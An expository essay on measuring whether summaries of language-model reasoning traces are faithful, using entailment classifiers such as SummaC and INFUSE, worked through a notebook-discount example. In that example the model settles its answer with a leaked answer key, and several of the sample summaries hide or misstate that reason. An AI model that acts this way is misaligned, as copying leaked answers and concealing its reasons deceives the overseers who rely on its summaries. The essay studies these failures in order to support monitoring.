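# Checking summaries of model reasoning with entailment measures

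## What a reasoning summary is and what it can be faithful to

Many current language models write out their reasoning before they answer or act. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, call them reasoning models because developers explicitly train them to reason at length in text. The full text a model writes while working towards an answer is its reasoning trace, or chain of thought. A trace for a school sum may take a few lines. According to OpenAI's developer guide, traces from its own models range from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens (words or fragments of words).

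Few people would read that much, and users of commercial systems often cannot, because the system shows them only a reasoning summary, a shorter text that is supposed to report what the trace contains. Anthropic's *Thinking*, a documentation page for the company's Claude models, has a sample summary for finding the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462. It names Euclid's algorithm, lists three divisions and ends with the answer, 21. A reader can check the divisions but cannot tell whether the trace also contained a false start or a lucky guess, because a summary that left those out would look the same.

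Someone who has both a reasoning trace and its summary, such as the developer, could compare them by eye, but not for millions of answers, so there is interest in automatic measures. Many of these estimate entailment, which is whether a reader who accepts one text would also accept another. Researchers built such measures for ordinary documents such as news stories. Unlike a news story, a reasoning trace is an account of the computation inside the model.

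### A trace about notebooks

A shop has the rule "10% off above 20 notebooks". A notebook costs 3 euros, and a customer buys 24. A model has to work out the price, and its trace has six steps:

1. 24 × 3 = 72.
2. A discount on the whole order gives 64.80.
3. A discount on only the four notebooks beyond 20 gives 70.80.
4. The wording does not settle which of the two the shop means.
5. According to a note in the prompt, the answer key has 64.80.
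6. So take the first reading and answer 64.80.

The arithmetic is right on both readings. Ten per cent of 72 euros is 7.20, and ten per cent of the 12 euros that the last four notebooks cost is 1.20. The two prices differ by six euros, and the model uses a leaked answer to choose between them. Step 5 therefore matters most to anyone deciding whether to trust this model with real invoices, which have no answer key.

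### From computation to trace, and from trace to summary

Two links connect the computation inside the model to the person who reads a summary, and either can fail while the other holds.

Process faithfulness is agreement between the trace and the computation that produced the answer (*Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?*, 2026). In *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026), Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues define a faithful trace as one that reflects the intermediate information the model relied on to reach its answer. In the notebook case, the model might have discounted the whole order anyway, so that step 5 mentions the note but the answer doesn't depend on it. To test for this, Nwadike and colleagues propose changing a step that ought to matter and seeing whether the answer changes. One could rewrite step 5 so that the key has 70.80 and let the model continue from there. If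 it still answers 64.80 every time, the trace overstated the note's role. Even Korbak and colleagues, who favour reading traces as a safety measure, accept that traces represent the reasoning process incompletely.

A summary is faithful if it agrees with the trace. For summaries of any kind, Li, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Faithfulness in Natural Language Generation*, treat faithfulness as factual consistency with the input, and call an output unfaithful if it contains any span that the input does not support. They distinguish this from factual correctness, which is agreement with the world. If step 1 had been 24 × 3 = 74, a faithful summary would have to give 74. A summary that gave 72 would be factually correct but unfaithful. Whether the steps are sound is a separate property, which Nwadike and colleagues call validity. A summary that corrects an invalid trace without marking the correction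 hides an error the reader may be looking for.

An entailment score compares two texts, the summary and the trace, so it bears only on whether the summary is faithful to the trace. Suppose the trace mentions the note in the prompt, but the note played no part in the model's computation. A summary that mentions the note is then faithful to the trace but misleading about the model. A summary that omits it misreports the trace, though it happens to be closer to what the model did. If the note had instead been decisive, every entailment score would be the same, because the texts would be the same. A high score is therefore evidence about how the model reached its answer only if there is separate evidence that the trace reflects the computation.

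### Entailment and the tools that estimate it

Linguists define entailment strictly. Sentence A entails sentence B if B is true in every possible situation where A is true. Poliak (2020), in *A Survey on Recognizing Textual Entailment as an NLP Evaluation*, contrasts this with the looser notion that language-processing researchers adopted for the Recognising Textual Entailment challenges, a series of public competitions. Under the guidelines for the second challenge, a text entails a statement if a person reading the text would typically infer that the statement is most likely true. The text assumed to be true is called the premise, and the statement tested against it is called the hypothesis.

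One pair from the challenges shows the gap between the two notions. The premise is that a team conducted 60,643 interviews with adults in 14 countries, and the hypothesis is that the team interviewed more than 60,000 adults in 14 countries. The annotators marked this as entailed, although it isn't logically certain, since some adults could have been interviewed twice. Under the guidelines, an inference only has to be very probable, and the reader can use common knowledge, such as that a company has a chief executive. But the premise must support every part of the hypothesis, or the answer is "no". The hypothesis need not support the premise. To test what a summary asserts, the trace should therefore be the premise and the summary the hypothesis.

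A natural language inference (NLI) classifier automates this judgement. It takes a premise and a hypothesis and labels the pair as entailment, neutral or contradiction. With the notebook trace as the premise, a good NLI model would label "The order came to 72 euros before any discount" as entailment, "The customer runs a school" as neutral and "The customer bought 30 notebooks" as contradiction.

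Such models learn from large sets of sentence pairs that people have labelled. Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015) collected 570,152 pairs for *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*. They showed paid workers a photo caption and asked each for one sentence that was definitely true of the photo, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. For a caption about two dogs running through a field, their sample sentences were that there are animals outdoors (entailment), that some puppies are running to catch a stick (neutral) and that the pets are sitting on a couch (contradiction). The captions (premises) average 14 tokens and the workers' sentences (hypotheses) average 8, much shorter than a reasoning trace that runs to thousands of tokens of algebra.

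Annotators also often disagree about which of the three labels applies. Bowman and colleagues had four more people label about a tenth of the pairs, and all five annotators agreed on only 58% of those. Agreement was weakest for neutral, with a kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of 0.60, against 0.77 for contradiction. This is a problem for checking summaries, because a claim that the summariser made up should be labelled neutral.

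A lexical overlap measure, which scores two texts by the words or word sequences they share, takes much less computation. ROUGE, a standard score for summaries, works this way, and so does a plain keyword match. But a high overlap does not guarantee entailment. In another pair from the challenges, "Capital punishment is a deterrent to crime" shares five of its seven words, or 71%, with "Capital punishment is a catalyst for more crime", yet the first sentence does not follow from the second. Overlap is still a serious baseline, and a more elaborate measure has to beat it to justify the extra computation. *Context-theoretic Semantics for Natural Language* (2020) mentions an entry in the second challenge that reached 60% accuracy by measuring overlap alone, as good as the best entries in the first challenge.

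The newest of these tools is the LLM judge, a language model prompted to grade a text. One might give it the notebook trace and a summary, and ask it to rate from 1 to 5 how well the trace supports the summary. The word "faithfulness" in such a prompt does not specify which link the judge should grade. *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025) uses a judge to assess process faithfulness. It prompts the judge to act as a "Faithfulness Auditor" and decide whether a chain of thought reflects the internal reasoning behind the answer. The judge works from the chain of thought and the final answer, so it has to rely on signs in the text, such as inconsistencies or abrupt jumps.

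All these tools can run unsupervised, in the restricted sense that they need no reference summary and no labels for the task at hand. A reference summary is one that a person has written as a standard for comparison, and the labels would mark pairs of traces and summaries as faithful or unfaithful. An off-the-shelf NLI model can score the notebook trace against a summary that was not in its training data. But the model was trained on human labels for a different task, half a million of them in the corpus of Bowman and colleagues.

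### Six summaries of the notebook trace

Here are six candidate summaries, in which "it" is the model.

| Summary | Text |
| --- | --- |
| A | All six steps, in brief |
| B | "It computed the total and applied the discount." |
| C | "It applied the discount to the four notebooks beyond 20, giving 70.80." |
| D | "It settled the reading from the wording and answered 64.80." |
| E | "It trusts answer keys over its own reasoning." |
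| F | "It found 72, then 64.80 with the discount on the whole order." |

A is the summary a careful person would write. Each of the others goes wrong in its own way.

B is an abstraction, a generalisation that drops detail but stays true of the trace, and it drops too much. It has little specificity, meaning that it rules out very little. B would fit a trace that ended at 70.80 just as well, or one in which the model never noticed that the rule was ambiguous. The words "the discount" hide the choice that takes up most of the trace.

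C is specific, and every part of it matches something in step 3. But the model calculated that figure without adopting it. C presents a reading the model only considered as the one it used, so anyone who relies on C will think the answer is 70.80. As Bowman and colleagues note about entailment in general, "A boat sank in the Pacific Ocean" and "A boat sank in the Atlantic Ocean" contradict each other only if both are about the same sinking. Likewise, C is true if it refers to the calculation in step 3 and false if it refers to the one behind the answer. Readers will assume the second, since they expect to learn from a summary how the model got its answer.

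D gives the correct answer but invents the reason for it. According to step 4, the wording does not settle the reading, but D states that it did and so leaves out the note. Li and colleagues call this an intrinsic error, one that recombines material from the source in a way that contradicts it. D also makes the reasoning look better than it was. A prompt in *MEMENTO* (2026), a work on compressing reasoning traces, guards against this by telling the summariser not to repair mistakes or solve the problem again.

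E overgeneralises. The trace records the model following an answer key once, but E describes this as a habit. E is also not quite right about that one occasion. The model's own reasoning had ended in a tie and the note broke it, so there was nothing for the key to override. Li and colleagues would call the claim about a habit an extrinsic error, meaning that the source neither supports nor contradicts it. E may well be true of the model, but testing it would require many prompts in which the key and the model's own conclusion disagree.

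F is the hardest to fault sentence by sentence. It contains no false statements, and its two figures are correct and in the right order. But it stops after step 2, so it omits the other reading, the undecided wording and the note. A reader would think the model took the whole-order discount to be the plain meaning of the rule, which is roughly what D states outright.

B and F are faithful under Li and colleagues' definition, because the trace supports every span in them. Their survey treats vague and general output separately, under informativeness. That division makes sense for a news story, where the summariser has to select what is salient. It works less well for reasoning, where leaving out step 5 changes the reader's understanding of why the model gave its answer. If summary faithfulness means agreement with the trace, it has to account for omissions as well as errors.

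The *MEMENTO* prompt goes some way towards this. The summariser must keep important rejected attempts and may not omit facts needed later, invent facts or paraphrase so heavily that conclusions become ambiguous. But "needed later" means needed to continue solving the problem. Once the model has reached 64.80, the remark about the answer key is no longer useful for the calculation, so a summariser following that standard could reasonably drop it. Someone checking on the model would want it kept. Which omissions count as unfaithful therefore depends partly on what the reader wants the summary for, so comparing the summary with the reasoning isn't enough to identify them.

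## What entailment can and cannot show, by logic alone

Even an entailment checker that never mislabelled a pair of texts would pass two of the bad summaries of the notebook trace, and its label for a third would depend on how someone wrote out the premise. Better classifiers won't remove these limits, because they come from the definition of entailment and from the way models write out their reasoning.

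### Why vague summaries pass

To apply the strict definition of entailment, we can picture each text as the set of possible situations that would make it true. A detailed text has a smaller set than a vague one because it rules out more situations. One text entails another when its set lies inside the other's. For example, "The model took 10% off the whole order" entails "The model applied a discount", but the second does not entail the first.

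If a trace T entails a summary S, it also entails any weaker summary S′, meaning one that S entails, because T's set lies inside S's set, which lies inside the set for S′. Making a passing summary vaguer in this way therefore can't make it fail. Cutting sentences from it can't either, since a text entails each of its own sentences. Cutting every sentence leaves an empty summary, which rules out nothing and so follows from every trace.

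The looser notion of entailment, which only requires a statement to be very probable given the text, doesn't help. Given the text T, a weaker statement S′ is always at least as probable as a stronger statement S, or P(S′ | T) ≥ P(S | T). A score that tracked this probability would never fall as the summary lost detail, and it would reach its maximum of 1 for the empty summary.

B and F both pass this way. B ("It computed the total and applied the discount") is a weaker version of what the trace states, and F ("It found 72, then 64.80 with the discount on the whole order") only repeats steps 1 and 2. If a developer generated several summaries and kept the highest-scoring one, the careful summary A could never score higher than B, because A entails B.

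Measures of consistency have this gap by design. *TRUE* (2022), which compares such measures on eleven datasets, tests only whether the factual information in a text is consistent with the source. One of the datasets, on chatbot replies, has separate labels for generic responses, hallucinations and off-topic replies, but *TRUE* merges all three into "inconsistent".

Psychologists used the same one-way condition in the 1970s. Kintsch and van Dijk (1978), in *Toward a Model of Text Comprehension and Production*, proposed that readers reduce a text to its gist by a few rules, and that the text must imply the gist. Under their rule of generalisation, a reader replaces several statements with a broader one that covers them. "It worked out two discounted prices" is such an abstraction of steps 2 and 3 of the notebook trace, and it meets the one-way condition.

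E ("It trusts answer keys over its own reasoning") is also a generalisation in the everyday sense, but in the opposite direction. The trace is compatible with a model that followed this key but would ignore the next one. E rules that out, so it doesn't follow from the trace. "Generalisation" therefore covers both abstraction, which leaves out some of what is in the trace, and overgeneralisation, which goes beyond it. The two can look very similar. "It relied on an answer key" is an abstraction and "It relies on answer keys" is an overgeneralisation, yet they differ only in tense and number. A forward test, with the trace as premise and the summary as hypothesis, would separate those two sentences, which a count of shared words could hardly do.

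### When a shorter sentence claims more

Deleting words from a summary can make its claims stronger. In a plain statement the deletion is safe, because "It found a discounted price" entails "It found a price". But "Mary didn't eat chocolate cookies" does not entail "Mary didn't eat cookies", although the reverse entailment holds. Linguists call the property behind this difference monotonicity. *Language Models Use Monotonicity to Assess NPI Licensing* (2021) defines a position in a sentence as upward monotone if it allows a step from a particular term to a general one, and downward monotone if it allows only the reverse. *NeuralLog* (2021), which describes an inference system, turns this into an editing rule that deletes modifiers in upward positions and inserts them in downward ones.

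A summariser can therefore turn a true sentence into a false one by deleting words in a downward position. In the table below, the sentences in the middle column are true of the notebook trace and those in the right column are false.

| Word | Before the cut | After the cut |
| --- | --- | --- |
| not | It did not answer with an undiscounted price. | It did not answer with a price. |
| all | All the discounted prices are below 72 euros. | All the prices are below 72 euros. |
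| only | Only step 3 calculates a partial discount. | Only step 3 calculates a discount. |
| if | If the customer gets a discount on the whole order, the price is 64.80. | If the customer gets a discount, the price is 64.80. |

*Can neural networks understand monotonicity reasoning?* (Yanaka, Mineshima and colleagues, 2019) lists many more words that create downward positions, including "without", "unless", "rarely" and "lack of". "All" reverses the direction only for the words directly after it, so "All workers joined for a French dinner" entails "All workers joined for a dinner". Two reversals cancel out, so "Not all the discounted prices are 64.80" entails "Not all the prices are 64.80". "Exactly" blocks entailment in both directions. The trace contains exactly two discounted prices but not exactly two prices, since the undiscounted 72 makes three.

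Adding a word to a claim with "only" isn't safe either. "Only step 5 mentions a note" does not entail "Only step 5 mentions a handwritten note", because nothing in the trace shows that the note was handwritten.

People find such sentences hard too. Yanaka and colleagues generated 15,339 pairs whose correct label follows from the grammar and asked three paid workers to label each one. All three gave the correct label for only 22% of the pairs. Some of the sentences were clumsy, and workers could mark them as unnatural, so this low figure overstates how much the logic confused them. Still, NLI models learn from labels that people supply, and those labels may be least reliable for such sentences. Reasoning traces are full of conditions and exceptions, which are easy to shorten, but shortening them carelessly may change their meaning.

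### A premise that contradicts itself

To work as a premise, a text should be consistent, meaning that all its statements can be true together. Some reasoning traces meet this condition. *Faithful Reasoning Using Large Language Models* (Creswell and Shanahan, 2022) defines a valid trace as one in which each step draws only on the given context or earlier conclusions, and each conclusion follows logically from what the step draws on. If the context is consistent, a valid trace is too, because everything in it follows from the context. The paper's system explored alternatives but kept each one in a separate trace.

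Current reasoning models write their alternatives into a single text. The notebook trace has a price of 64.80 in step 2 and a price of 70.80 in step 3. If both are plain assertions about what the customer owes, they contradict each other, and in classical logic a contradiction entails every statement whatsoever. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paraconsistent Logic* (1996) uses the term "explosive" for logics with this property. The derivation is short:

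1. The price is 64.80.
2. So either the price is 64.80 or the customer runs a school, since an "or" statement needs only one true half.
3. But the price is 70.80, so it is not 64.80.
4. So the customer runs a school.

No situation makes a contradictory text true, so its set of situations is empty. The empty set is a subset of every set, so if the premise is contradictory, all six summaries pass, including E.

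Neither people nor NLI models reason like this in practice, but then the right label is unclear. "The price is 64.80" follows from one step and contradicts another, and the classifier has to output one label for the pair.

Grading the trace itself raises a related difficulty. *Measuring Reasoning Quality in LLMs* (2026) measures a trace's reliability by using NLI to find contradictions between steps. This seems reasonable for steps the model treats as true. In the notebook trace, though, steps 2 and 3 contradict each other because the model identified an ambiguity. A trace that missed the second reading would not contain this contradiction.

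The Stanford article describes several ways that logicians have developed to reason from inconsistent texts without explosion. The earliest formal system, by the Polish logician Jaśkowski, treats the text as a discussion between people who disagree, so that each assertion A becomes "it is possible that A". Both prices can then be accepted without contradiction, and the statement about the school no longer follows. However, "the price is 70.80" now counts as a consequence of the trace, which is the false impression that C gives. Rescher and Manor's approach, which takes the largest consistent subsets of the premises and accepts whatever follows from any one of them, has the same problem because one of those subsets contains step 3's price without step 2's.

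Adaptive logic is closer to how a person reads a trace. It allows a conclusion provisionally and withdraws it if a contradiction undermines it. But a contradiction between two prices doesn't determine which one to withdraw. That requires knowing that the model adopted the first reading in step 6. And once 70.80 is removed, the premises no longer support a summary that accurately mentions it as an option the model considered.

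A checker needs to know whether the model adopted an idea, rejected it or simply stopped pursuing it, and the text often leaves this unclear. *ARBOR* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) rebuilds traces as trees, using a language model to label each step as, for instance, assuming something, verifying it or pruning a branch. In one trace, on a logic puzzle, the model switches to a different case at step 86 and again at step 113, each time with a typical switching phrase. At step 86 it abandons a case that could still have worked, while at step 113 it leaves one it has already ruled out. When the researchers asked expert annotators to judge such switches, they also showed them the tree, because the text rarely made clear whether the abandoned branch was still viable. These traces come from Qwen3-8B, a small model, and larger ones may signal changes of mind more clearly.

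An abandoned step also may not be wrong. Feng, Kempe and colleagues (2025), in *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?*, turned the traces of ten reasoning models into graphs and calculated the share of steps in "failed" branches. They call a branch "failed" if the model gave up on it, and a trace can reach a wrong answer without any failed steps. In the notebook case, 70.80 is correct arithmetic and may be what the shop charges, so a summary with the words "it wrongly calculated 70.80" would misreport the trace.

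Abandoned steps can also affect the answer. Feng and colleagues took traces that had ended in wrong answers, deleted the failed branches, and let the models continue from the edited text. Accuracy rose substantially, so the failed branches had been influencing what came after them. A summariser that removes every dead end may therefore remove part of the explanation for the answer.

### Conjectures, and reports of what the model did

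A premise should also be something the text asserts, and much of a trace is conjecture. Step 3 says that if the discount covers only the four notebooks beyond 20, the price is 70.80. C drops the "if" ("It applied the discount to the four notebooks beyond 20, giving 70.80"). If someone gives step 3 to a classifier as a flat statement, the classifier will correctly find that C follows from it, almost word for word, because the error was already made when the conjecture was entered as a fact.

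A summary also differs from a trace in form. It reports what the model did, whereas most of a trace consists of content, such as 24 × 3 = 72. Neither kind of statement entails the other. A partial discount would come to 70.80 whether or not any model had considered it, and a model can consider a price that is wrong. A correct equation is true in every possible situation, so under the strict definition any text entails it. The line "17 × 3 = 51" would therefore pass in a summary of the notebook trace, although the model never did that calculation.

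The trace and the summary have to be in the same form before they can be compared. Adding reporting words to the trace is better than removing them from the summary, because removing them would turn "it considered 70.80" into "the price is 70.80", and an honest summary would then look the same as C. With reporting words added, step 3 becomes "The model considered that a discount on the four notebooks beyond 20 would give 70.80", and step 6 becomes "The model adopted the first reading and answered 64.80". This removes the contradiction, since a model can consider two incompatible prices. C is not entailed, because considering a partial discount does not entail applying one, and the stray sum is not entailed either.

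This rewriting also has problems, because a person or model must label every step "considered", "concluded" or "rejected", and the raw text often doesn't make clear which applies. The language model that labels steps in Li and colleagues' *ARBOR* reached an accuracy of at least 0.89 on each of three kinds of puzzle. Even so, an accuracy of 0.89 means about eleven wrong labels in a hundred steps, and puzzles have a fixed set of moves that ordinary reasoning lacks.

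A report can also be false even though its content follows from what the model wrote. An example is the summary sentence "The model noticed that the two prices differ by six euros". The difference follows from steps 2 and 3, but the model never compares the two prices in the trace, so the sentence credits it with an observation it didn't write down. A checker that tests only the content would accept the sentence.

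Even "considered" is slightly too strong, because the trace strictly supports only "the model wrote that ...". Rewording the premise cannot show whether the model's computation involved any such consideration, which is a question of process faithfulness.

### Order and "because"

If a trace entails each sentence of a summary, it entails all of them together. Testing sentence by sentence would therefore lose nothing if the summary meant no more than its sentences combined, but it usually means more. For example, a summary might say, "It chose the whole-order reading. It found a note with the same answer." Steps 6 and 5 of the trace, respectively, support these sentences. But readers will assume that the events happened in the order given and conclude that the model decided on its own and then found confirmation. In the trace, the model found the note first and chose the reading because of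 it.

"Because" can mislead in the same way within one sentence. "It took the first reading because the wording was unclear" joins step 4 to step 6, and both halves are accurate. But the unclear wording only explains why the model needed a tie-breaker, and the model took the first reading because of the note.

Mistakes of this kind also occur in ordinary summaries. *Fine-Grained Natural Language Inference Based Faithfulness Evaluation for Diverse Summarisation Tasks* (Zhang, Xu and Perez-Beltrachini, 2024) uses human annotations with a category for sentences that a summary links incorrectly. It also reports that, depending on the dataset, between 18% and 48% of summary sentences combine material from more than one source sentence. In at least half of those cases, the source sentences don't fall within a window of five sentences.

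One method splits long summary sentences into shorter ones before testing them. This makes it easier to find the support for each part, but splitting at "because" removes the claim that most needs testing, which is that one part is the reason for the other. Testing that claim would require keeping the sentence whole and comparing it with steps 4, 5 and 6 together. Even then, the test could show at most that the summary gives the same reason as the trace.

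### Running the test backwards

An obvious way to catch vague summaries is to also test whether the summary entails the trace. B then fails because "applied the discount" doesn't specify which discount, and F fails because nothing in it implies that there was a note. Requiring entailment in both directions amounts to requiring a paraphrase, and *TRUE* points out that part of a source text can be consistent with the whole without being a paraphrase of it.

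A useful summary leaves out too much to be a paraphrase of the trace. To entail the trace in its "the model considered" form, a summary would have to entail every step. Even A would probably fail, because if it gives the total as 72 euros, that doesn't establish that the model multiplied 24 by 3. For a trace of tens of thousands of tokens, no one-paragraph summary could come close. Regular stretches can be compressed, since "It tried every divisor from 2 to 30 and none worked" entails 29 separate reports, but false starts and second thoughts can't be compressed that way. Any summary short enough to be worth reading will therefore fail full reverse entailment, and a test that both A and F fail doesn't help choose between them.

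The reverse test can't replace the forward one, either. A copy of the trace with invented sentences added would pass it, because extra sentences only strengthen a premise. A summary that contradicted itself would also pass, since a contradiction entails everything. Zhang and colleagues use the reverse direction only to help find the source sentences that bear on a given summary sentence, and take the final score from the forward direction.

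A more workable version measures how much of the trace the summary supports, rather than requiring it to support the whole trace. Researchers have several formulas for this kind of coverage test. Counting steps is not enough, because a summary that omits only step 1 and a summary that omits only step 5 each cover five of the six steps. Omitting step 5 hides the reason for the answer, while omitting step 1 does little harm, because a reader who knows that 64.80 is the price after 10% off can work back to 72.

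Some steps must therefore count for more than others, but entailment doesn't rank them, and neither do two rules that one could apply mechanically. Under a second rule of Kintsch and van Dijk, a reader may delete any statement that isn't needed to interpret a later one. Nothing comes after step 6, so the reader can delete it. Nothing that remains then depends on step 5, so it can go too, followed by steps 4 and 3 for the same reason. That leaves only F, and if the reader continues, F goes as well. In Kintsch and van Dijk's model, a schema representing the reader's goals controls the rules so that they don't produce "virtually meaningless abstractions".

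The other mechanical rule would be to keep only the chain of results that the answer derives from. Li and colleagues define such a chain in *ARBOR* to locate errors. For the notebook trace, the chain would run from 72 to 64.80, which is F again. The note isn't on the chain, because the model calculated 64.80 before it used the note to choose that price.

A check on reasoning summaries therefore needs a forward test for what the summary asserts, a coverage test for what it leaves out, and a rule for which steps matter, based on the reader's purpose. For example, a reader who wants to know whether the model can handle real invoices might require a summary to mention any source from which the model copied its answer. B and F would both fail that requirement, however many other steps they covered.

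## How entailment scores for summaries are computed

Most entailment measures for summaries run the forward test, which checks whether the source entails the summary. They differ in how much of each text the classifier receives at once and in how they combine its outputs, so a summary can pass one measure and fail another. These measures were designed for news stories, scientific papers and meeting transcripts, but they can be applied to reasoning by using the trace as the source.

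### One call for the whole text

The simplest design runs the classifier once, with the trace T as premise and the whole summary S as hypothesis. The NLI model outputs three probabilities that add up to 1, for entailment, neutral and contradiction. The first of them is the score:

score(T, S) = P(entailment | premise T, hypothesis S)

The version in *TRUE* uses T5-11B, a language model with 11 billion parameters. The researchers trained it further on Adversarial NLI (ANLI), a set of text pairs that annotators wrote so that existing classifiers would mislabel them. They capped the input at 2,048 tokens, which is enough for most news stories. A trace of 20,000 tokens would have to be split into about ten chunks, and the result would then depend heavily on how the chunk scores were combined. Suppose one chunk fully supports a one-sentence summary and scores 1, while the other nine are unrelated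 to it and score 0. The maximum is 1, but the average is only 0.1. Zhang and colleagues average the chunk scores in the whole-document baseline they compare with their own method. On long traces, averaging would give many good summaries low scores.

Long premises can also make entailment measures less accurate even when they fit within the limit. In *TRUE*, the three best measures became worse at separating consistent from inconsistent texts once the source exceeded 200 tokens. The T5 model still performed fairly well, with an AUC above 0.825 on sources of more than 500 tokens. AUC is the chance that a consistent text outscores an inconsistent one, and guessing gives 0.5. Zhang and colleagues used a smaller classifier on longer documents, and their whole-document baseline gave most faithful sentences a score close to zero. They point out that premises in widely used NLI training sets average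 between 16 and 80 tokens.

### One score for every pair of sentences

Laban, Schnabel and colleagues (2021), in *SummaC*, blame this mismatch in length for the failure of earlier attempts to check summaries with NLI models. Their method splits the source into M sentences and the summary into N, and runs the classifier on all M × N pairs. Let Eᵢⱼ be the entailment probability when source sentence i is the premise and summary sentence j the hypothesis. For each summary sentence, the basic version keeps the best source sentence, then averages:

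score = (1/N) Σⱼ maxᵢ Eᵢⱼ

In the paper's example, the three sentences of a summary have best scores of 0.98, 0.99 and 0.04. The average is 0.67, and the 0.04 identifies the third sentence as unsupported. The classifier missed this error when it was given the same document and summary in one piece, putting the probability of entailment at 0.91.

The table below applies the method to three summaries of the notebook trace. Summary B is "It computed the total and applied the discount", C is "It applied the discount to the four notebooks beyond 20, giving 70.80" and D is "It settled the reading from the wording and answered 64.80". The probabilities are invented, but a reasonable classifier might give similar ones.

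| Premise | B | C | D |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Step 1: 24 × 3 = 72 | 0.30 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Step 2: discount on the whole order gives 64.80 | 0.35 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Step 3: discount beyond 20 gives 70.80 | 0.25 | 0.97 | 0.01 |
| Step 4: the wording does not settle it | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Step 5: the key has 64.80 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Step 6: take the first reading, answer 64.80 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.06 |
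| Highest score for a single step | 0.35 | 0.97 | 0.06 |
| Steps 1 and 2 joined | 0.95 | 0.02 | 0.04 |

Each summary is a single sentence, so its SummaC score is the highest figure in its column. If 0.5 is the pass mark, C passes and B fails, even though B is true of the trace and C misreports it. B fails because it draws on two steps and neither is enough to entail it alone. It would score 0.95 against the two steps joined together. C passes because it matches step 3 almost word for word, and NLI models tend to give higher scores to sentences that share words.

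D correctly gets a low score, but only because no step supports it. Step 4 contradicts D, but contradictions don't affect the maximum. If one step had supported D, the contradiction in step 4 would have made no difference to its score, just as steps 2 and 6 make no difference to C's. Adding "the model considered" to step 3 might solve this, but a better classifier wouldn't.

Long traces make the problem worse. Adding steps can raise the maximum score but never lower it, so every option the model tried and dropped is another possible match for a false summary. Classifier errors also accumulate. If an unsupported claim had a 1-in-1,000 chance of a spuriously high score against each sentence, and these errors were independent, the chance of at least one such score in a 1,000-sentence trace would be 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%.

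Laban and colleagues were concerned about this sensitivity to extreme values, and their second version uses every score in a column instead of only the maximum. It sorts the scores in each column into 50 bins of width 0.02 and counts the scores in each bin. A layer with 50 learned weights turns the counts into one number per summary sentence, and the method averages these numbers as before. With only five bins, the counts would be [3, 3, 0, 0, 0] for B, [5, 0, 0, 0, 1] for C and [6, 0, 0, 0, 0] for D. Unlike the maximum, the counts show that three steps partly support B. They don't show which step gave which score, so C looks like any other well-supported claim. The researchers learned the weights from news articles, and the articles in one of their test sets average 33 sentences. A trace of 1,000 sentences would produce counts about 30 times as large, and it is unclear how well the weights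 would work on those.

Laban and colleagues recommend using single sentences as premises, but their own results are less clear. They measured balanced accuracy against human labels, which is the average of the share of consistent summaries passed and the share of inconsistent ones caught. With a classifier trained only on MNLI, a general collection of NLI pairs, splitting both texts into sentences raised the basic version's balanced accuracy from 56.4% to 70.3%. With a classifier also trained on VitaminC, a set of Wikipedia claims with contrasting evidence, the basic version reached 72.1% with or without splitting. Its best result, 73.1%, came from checking one summary sentence at a time against the whole document. Splitting the source seems to have mainly compensated for a weak classifier.

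### A premise built for each claim

Between one sentence and the whole text there are many possible premises, and INFUSE, the method of Zhang and colleagues, builds one for each summary sentence:

1. Run the classifier on every source sentence paired with the summary sentence, in both directions. Add the two entailment probabilities and rank the source sentences by the total.
2. Put the top-ranked sentence into an empty premise and run the classifier in the forward direction.
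3. Add the next sentence and run it again. Continue for as long as the probability of "neutral" keeps falling.
4. When it stops falling, stop, and take the entailment probability as the score.

The idea is that a premise with relevant material should push the classifier away from "neutral", towards either entailment or contradiction. (The paper's pseudocode leaves out the sentence that triggered the stop, while its prose counts it. The example below follows the pseudocode.)

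For B, assume that the reverse scores don't change the order of the steps. Step 2 enters first, and the probability of "neutral" is, say, 0.63. Adding step 1 lowers it to 0.04, with entailment at 0.95. Adding step 3 raises "neutral" to 0.05, so the procedure stops and B scores 0.95. This result depends on step 1 entering before step 3, and its score in the matrix is only slightly higher, at 0.30 to 0.25. If step 3 had come second, "neutral" might not have fallen, and the procedure would then have stopped with a score of 0.35, without reaching step 1. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their rule can stop too early and suggest stopping only when "neutral" rises by a large margin.

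C still passes. The procedure adds step 3 to the premise first, which leaves the "neutral" score close to zero. The next sentence can hardly lower it further, so the procedure stops. It never adds step 6, where the model adopts the other reading, because the ranking favours sentences that support the claim. SENTLI, an earlier method that Zhang and colleagues use for comparison, builds a premise of five sentences from those with the highest entailment and contradiction scores. For C, it would probably include step 2 or step 6, which give a different price. The classifier might still get the label wrong, but the premise would at least contain evidence against C.

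For a trace of 1,000 sentences and a summary of ten, the ranking alone requires 20,000 runs of the classifier, twice as many as SummaC needs.

### Splitting the summary into claims

INFUSE also has a variant that splits long summary sentences, using a smaller T5 model that the researchers trained to do this. One example is a sentence about the airline Lufthansa's legal challenge against a strike, which "could lead to the cancellation of more than 1,000 flights". No single sentence of the article supports all of that, and the best one scored only 0.61 on the paper's rescaled figures. Splitting the summary sentence helped to separate the supported half from the unsupported one. The best score was then 7.81 for the legal challenge and 1.74 for the cancellations, because the article doesn't give the number of flights.

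The variant gives each summary sentence the score of its weakest claim and then averages over the sentences. If cⱼₖ is the k-th claim in sentence j, and e(cⱼₖ) is the entailment probability for that claim against the premise built for it, then

score = (1/N) Σⱼ minₖ e(cⱼₖ)

D splits into "It settled the reading from the wording", which might score 0.01, and "It answered 64.80", which might score 0.97. The minimum is 0.01, so D clearly fails. Averaging the two scores would have given D 0.49, just below a pass mark of 0.5. B splits into a claim about the total and a claim about the discount. Each follows from a single step, so B would now pass even in a comparison of single sentences. Splitting doesn't help C, because step 3 supports both of its parts.

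Splitting sentences into claims brings little benefit in practice. Across the document sets that Zhang and colleagues tested, it raised the average AUC from 0.658 to 0.661. It helped with summaries of chemistry papers (0.54 to 0.59) but hurt with a set of news summaries (0.76 to 0.73), and the researchers suspect that splitting sentences that are already short only adds noise. *MiniCheck* (2024), which presents a small model for checking claims against documents, reports similarly mixed results. Splitting raised the balanced accuracy of GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, from 75.3% to 75.6%, but lowered that of the paper's own best checker from 74.7% to 73.3%. It also multiplied the time and cost by two to four. Splitting is still useful to readers because a failed claim shows where the summary went wrong.

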